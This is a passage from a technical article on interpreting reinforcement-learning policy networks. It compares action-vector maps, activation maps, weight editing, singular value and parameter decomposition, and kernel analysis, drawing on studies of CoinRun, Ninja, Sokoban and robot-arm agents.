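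The effect on probabilities can be calculated from recorded states, and behavioural distance already predicts much of it, because averaging moves each of the two logits by half their difference. Measuring the return, the total reward the agent collects, adds new information but requires running the edited policy in its environment, where its first mistakes may lead it into unfamiliar states. If a swap changes the probabilities greatly but leaves the return the same, the two actions are probably interchangeable in practice, and the policy had merely come to choose one of them more often. If the return falls sharply, the policy depended on the difference between them.

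Four families of ten actions give 180 pairs within families and 600 across them. The mean damage from averaging two actions' vectors should be lower for pairs within a family. The comparison should match pairs by how often the policy takes the actions, because averaging the vectors of two actions it never takes does no damage, whatever the vectors are.

An edit is a stronger test if it targets a particular ability and the researcher predicts the failure in advance. For example, setting the brake's weight on the cart's obstacle feature to zero should stop the cart from braking at obstacles but leave its steering mostly intact. The probability of braking when the way is blocked falls from 82.6% to 8.0%, while the probability of steering left towards a goal on the left changes only from 50.7% to 53.0%. The researcher can calculate this outcome with simple arithmetic because the network is so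 small, but in a larger network the prediction could fail because other features may carry the same information.

In 2020, researchers carried out this kind of test on a policy network for CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. They first analysed the network's activations and found one direction that responded to buzzsaws and another that responded to enemies moving left. They then edited the weights of the following layer by hand to remove one direction v from its input, using the matrix

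P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

Multiplying a vector by P removes the part that points along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused it to fail:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Edited to ignore buzzsaws | Edited to ignore enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
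| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly produced the predicted failure. This is much better evidence than a label on a cluster, because the edits could easily have done nothing or made the agent play worse in general. The second edit was less precise than the first. Collisions with enemies moving right rose eightfold, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

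Neither edit made the agent completely blind to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it failed because of them on 32.2% of levels, far more often than the edited agent did. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the direction the researchers had found.

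## What do activations and other weight analyses show that a map of weights does not?

The CoinRun edits started from the network's activations, not its action vectors. A map of action vectors covers only the last linear step and compares how the actions weight the hidden features. It doesn't show what the features detect, how the earlier layers compute them or which states lead the policy to choose a given action.

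Suppose the warehouse cart's earlier layers had learned the two features the other way round, so that the first responds to an obstacle and the second to a goal on the left, while the output weights stayed the same. The cart would then brake 78% of the time when the goal is to the left and turn left 96% of the time when the way is blocked. It would be dangerous, but its action map would be exactly the same as before.

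### Grouping game states without t-SNE

Maps of activations, such as Zahavy and colleagues' Atari maps, show which states the network processes in similar ways. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) criticised how researchers had made these maps. Atari scenes are fixed, so states may cluster only because their pixels are alike. Researchers also have to define features and label regions by hand, and the t-SNE layout changes from run to run.

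Their alternative is a module that learns together with the agent. A small network g, with layers of 128 and 2 units, turns the agent's features f(s) into a position on a plane. For the states in each training batch, the method computes the similarities

p_ij = d(i,j) / Σ_{k≠l} d(k,l), with d(i,j) = (1 + ‖f(s_i) − f(s_j)‖² / α)^(−(α+1)/2)

Applying the same formula to the positions g(f(s)) gives q_ij, and training lowers −Σ p_ij log q_ij. Unlike t-SNE, this method uses the same curve in both spaces, with α = 20, and has no bandwidth search. Adding a constant to all the squared distances therefore changes the similarities instead of cancelling out. But a curve with α = 20 is close to a Gaussian, so the crowding problem could return.

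The module also assigns states to clusters. It keeps eight reference points on the plane and gives each state the number of the nearest one. Training moves the reference points towards the states around them, and the policy receives the cluster number as an extra input. The full loss is

L = L_RL + c × (500 L_map + L_cluster)

where L_RL is the agent's ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and L_map is the expression in p and q. The factor c grows with the agent's score and reaches 1 at 80% of the maximum score, because the features of a weak agent are too disordered to cluster.

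Zhang and colleagues tested the module on CoinRun, Ninja, FruitBot and Jumper. These four games generate new levels, so states with the same meaning often look different. Agents with the module scored about as well as agents without it. The researchers also collected nearly 25,000 states from CoinRun. Halving the number of states or changing the random seed rearranged the t-SNE map, but the remaining states stayed where they were on the learned map.

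This stability makes maps of different recordings comparable, but it isn't evidence of accuracy. Once training ends, g is a fixed function, so a state's position can't depend on the other states or on a plotting seed. A second agent trained from different starting weights could still have a quite different map.

In Ninja, the agent jumps across ledges towards a mushroom at the far right. One cluster contained states before a jump to a higher ledge, and another contained states before a jump to a ledge at the same height or lower. A third seemed to represent approaching the mushroom, but states fell into it when the right-hand wall came into view, whether or not a mushroom was visible. In one episode without a visible mushroom, the agent walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time and stayed in this cluster throughout. A map of the game's actions could not reveal this mistake, because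 it does not show walls or mushrooms.

Fifteen people also watched clips grouped by cluster and rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that the clips in a cluster showed the same skill. The average rating was between 4.1 and 4.3, depending on the game. The reported results include no ratings of randomly grouped clips, so it is hard to judge how high these averages are.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that reinforcement learning itself leads agents to group states by meaning, because their module changes the features it is supposed to display. The training loss, −Σ p_ij log q_ij, equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and q plus the entropy of p. Training can reduce that entropy by pulling some states' features together and pushing others apart. The paper notes that denser clusters on the plane carry over to the features.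 The ordinary agent's features formed no clear clusters, although the researchers checked this only with t-SNE.

### Watching a recurrent agent's memory form

Maps made at several stages of training can show how a representation develops. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, made such maps for recurrent networks, which carry a memory h_t from one step to the next. They compared two ways of updating the memory after an action a:

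Additive: h_t = f(W x_t + w_a + b)

Multiplicative: h_t = f(W_a x_t)

Here x_t is the new observation joined to the old memory, and f is a nonlinear function. The additive network has one vector per action, w_a, which could be plotted as a point on a map, while the multiplicative network has a matrix per action. For 18 Atari actions, 1,024 inputs and 1,024 memory units, the researchers estimate that using the matrices would raise the number of parameters from 2 million to 38 million.

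One of their test environments is a ring of ten positions, only one of which gives a signal. The agent moves around the ring at random and learns to predict the signal, so it has to remember how far it has moved. If it remembers well, its memory states should form ten clusters, one per position. A map of action vectors would not be useful here, because there are only two actions.

In t-SNE maps made after 300,000 training steps, the multiplicative network's memory states grouped mostly by position, while the additive network's states separated partly by position but also strongly by the previous action. Schlegel and colleagues compared maps from different stages of training to see whether the additive network was just learning more slowly. The multiplicative network's states had also separated by action at 100,000 steps, but this separation had largely disappeared by 300,000. The additive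 network's states still separated by action after 500,000 steps, so slower learning is probably not the whole explanation.

The maps come from only a few training runs. In the main comparison, the researchers used the random seed with which the additive network did best. In that network's median run, its memory failed to separate the positions. The multiplicative network also had lower prediction errors on average over 50 runs, which is firmer evidence than the maps.

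All these methods depend on which states the researchers record. Schlegel and colleagues warn that in larger environments, randomly generated data could leave out much of what an agent may encounter. This is harder to fix in recurrent networks because their memory depends on earlier steps, so researchers have to record coherent episodes rather than feed in the missing states one at a time.

Weights can show some of what recorded activations miss. If all the cart's recordings came from an empty warehouse, the obstacle feature would stay inactive, and an activation map would not show what it does. The output matrix would still contain the brake's weight of 2.0 on that feature, but no one could tell from that number alone that the feature responds to obstacles. Learning that would take recordings with obstacles or an analysis of the earlier layers.

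### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to analyse any layer's weights without recordings. It writes the weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices:

W = Σ_r σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

For an input h, the layer then computes

W h = Σ_r σ_r (v_r · h) u_r

Each part measures how far the input points in the direction v_r, multiplies the result by the strength σ_r and adds that much of the pattern u_r to the output. All the input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are all the output patterns. The cart's output matrix, after centring, has two parts:

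| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength σ | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Input direction v (goal to the left, way blocked) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Effect on "steer left" | −0.53 | 0.29 |
| Effect on "steer hard left" | −0.27 | 0.29 |
| Effect on "steer right" | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| Effect on "brake" | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Part 1 favours braking over the left turns when the obstacle feature outweighs the goal feature. Part 2 separates steering right from all the other actions. For a centred output layer, SVD is the calculation behind PCA, and multiplying each part's effect on an action by that part's strength gives the action's exact coordinate on one axis of a PCA map. SVD also gives the input directions, which a PCA map normally leaves out. Each input direction is the combination of hidden features that its axis stands for.

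The strengths measure the size of the layer's response to an input of length one. They don't measure importance, because such inputs may never occur and later layers may not use the response. Rescaling a ReLU unit also changes the strengths without changing the policy. The cart's two strengths are close together, and when strengths are close, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions by a large angle.

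SVD can also mix features that are separate in the network. When the way is blocked, the cart's features are (0, 2), and both SVD parts contribute to the logits even though only the second feature is active. Splitting the matrix by feature would describe this state with one part, but SVD can't produce that split because the two features' action-weight vectors are not perpendicular.

Parameter decomposition looks for a way to split a network's weights into parts so that each input needs only a few of them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides every weight matrix into rank-one matrices, each linking one input direction to one output pattern. Its predecessor used far more memory because each component was as large as the whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) develops the method further and applies it to a four-layer language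 model with 67 million parameters.

The formula resembles SVD:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

But the directions no longer have to be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. The parts are trained to add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible. The network should need as few of them as possible for any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave its output almost unchanged.

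The test for the last condition replaces W with a weakened version, which in simplified form is

W(m) = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ

The factor m_c is 1 for every part needed for the input and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the rest. The 2025 method drew these factors at random, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues search for the ones that do the most damage, which makes the test much harder to pass by luck. For the cart with its way blocked, the part for the goal feature would pass because it contributes nothing in that state, but neither of the SVD parts would.

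Bushnaq and colleagues report that the parts are easy to interpret. For example, two parts in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". The researchers also edited by hand some weights involved in predicting emotions, which they present as a proof of concept for predictable editing.

This links weights to function more closely than distances or singular values do. But the method requires many inputs as well as the weights, so a part that matters only in rare situations could appear unnecessary. The model is also small and was trained to predict text, so a robot or game policy might not divide as neatly.

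### A Sokoban agent explained from its weights

Researchers have used a network's weights to explain in unusual detail how it plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a trained network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then examined how the same network's weights build this plan.

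The network has three recurrent layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid of activations with one value for each square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 of them "path channels". In a path channel for "right", a high value on a square means that a box or the player will later move right from that square. Of the other 37 channels, 16 represent the next action or the positions of objects, and 21 had no clear meaning.

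These labels make the weights readable. The layers are convolutional, so they apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square. In idealised form, the kernel that connects a "right" channel to itself computes

new value at (x, y) = w × old value at (x − 1, y) + other terms

If w is positive, a planned push to the right on one square produces another on the next square, and the plan grows away from the box. Similar kernels extend plans backwards from the targets. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions and produce turns, so the network tends to continue plans straight where it can. Obstacles add negative values, which stop the plan. The same kernels then carry these negative values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so an alternative route can develop.

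To see how a plan begins, the researchers had to deal with two linear layers that first process the image. The individual weights of such layers mean little, because many different pairs of layers compute the same function. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the layers together with the weights that feed their output into the recurrent layer:

A = W_recurrent W_second W_first

The product of the two image layers' weights stays the same however the computation is divided between them. Multiplying them gave 9 × 9 kernels that start short paths next to boxes, targets and the player. This works only because no nonlinear step separates the layers, so it doesn't remove the scaling problem in ReLU networks.

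The researchers tested the labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps:

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

They also changed channel values to make the agent take a different action. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 88.1% of the time when they changed the channels for boxes and the player together. Changing only the player's channels worked 53.2% of the time, because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box.

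Both experiments test what the channels represent more than how the kernels work. The most direct test of the kernels was to multiply the plan-extending weights by 1.4, which should keep longer plans stable. With this change, an agent trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares solved a 40 × 40 level. The successful prediction is impressive, although it concerns a single level. The researchers found similar channels and kernels in four other trained networks.

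Taufeeque and colleagues call their explanation partial, but it describes how the policy arrives at a move. A map of Sokoban's four directions could at most show which of them have similar output weights. The researchers still needed activations to label the channels before they could read the kernels. Convolution also helped, because each position in a kernel corresponds to a neighbouring square, whereas weights in a fully connected layer have no such built-in meaning.

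### Are the large weights the important ones?

Large weights have the most influence on distances between action vectors, but they may not matter most to the policy. An early reason to suspect this comes from Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*. They trained two kinds of simulated robot arm, Fetch and Jaco, to reach for a target using camera images. Some of the agents trained with randomly changing colours and textures, which should help them cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

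General statistics of the weights, such as their average size, showed no particular trends. Resetting one layer at a time to its values from before training was more informative. The recurrent layer had changed noticeably during training, but nearly all the agents still worked well after the reset. In the Fetch agents, the same was true of the policy layer, which contains the action vectors. A map of those vectors would therefore show differences that the agent largely did not need. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that networks with fixed, evenly spaced output rows can play well.

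Dai and colleagues also switched off individual units. This usually had little effect on the Fetch agents, but in one agent, switching off a single unit raised the failure rate to 40%.

Their analysis of activations answered a different question, namely whether the network ignores irrelevant visual changes. They recorded activations under several visual conditions, such as dim light or a reflective table, and calculated an entanglement score:

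E = −average of log(similarity to states from the same condition / similarity to all states)

A high score means states from different conditions are mixed. In the recurrent layer of Fetch agents that also received joint positions, the score was 0.45 after ordinary training and 1.15 after training with random visuals. The geometric average of the share of similarity that stayed within a condition fell from 64% to 32%. The researchers calculated the scores from t-SNE positions instead of the original activations, which is a weakness.

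Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether large weights are important, in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* The "neurons" in their title are single weights, and the networks classify images, so the results carry over to policies only by analogy. The researchers ranked the weights by absolute size and by how much accuracy changed when they set each one to zero. Only about 25% of the weights in the largest 10% were also in the most important 10%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

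As a group, large weights affected accuracy more than randomly chosen ones. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest 10% of weights in a ResNet-18 network lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, while adding it to a random 10% lowered it by 6 points. Dividing the weights instead lowered accuracy by 79 points for the largest and 3 for the random set, but this comparison is less fair because division changes large weights by larger amounts.

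They also permanently removed the largest 10% of the weights and retrained the rest. ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50 stayed at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, although the paper's abstract describes the lasting loss as only 10–20%. The damage came mainly from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. When they removed other bands of large weights, retraining restored almost all the accuracy.

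Chen and colleagues caution that the importance ranking is unreliable because removing one weight from a large network changes its accuracy by little more than noise. They also report no significance tests. The low overlap could therefore be partly a measurement problem, but neither result justifies assuming that a large weight is important.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in the data they need as well as in the questions they can answer:

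| Method | Data needed | Question answered | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of action vectors | Output weights | Which actions use the hidden features similarly? | Distances can reflect scaling or rarely used actions |
| t-SNE map of activations | Trained network and recorded states | Which states does the network process similarly? | Unvisited states are missing, and similar inputs can create clusters |
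| Learned map with clusters | A new training run with the extra module | Which situations and behaviours belong together? | The module can create some of the structure it displays |
| Singular value decomposition | One layer's weights | Which input directions produce the largest outputs? | Those inputs may never occur, or later layers may ignore the outputs |
| Parameter decomposition | All the weights and many inputs | Which parts of the weights does a given input need? | Parts for rare situations can appear unnecessary |
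| Reading kernels | Weights, plus recordings to label the channels | How does the network compute its decision? | Labels can be wrong or incomplete |
| Removing units or resetting layers | Trained network and its environment | Which parts does performance depend on? | Other parts can compensate and hide a part's role |
| Ranking weights by size | Weights | Where are the largest weights? | Size is a poor guide to the importance of a single weight |
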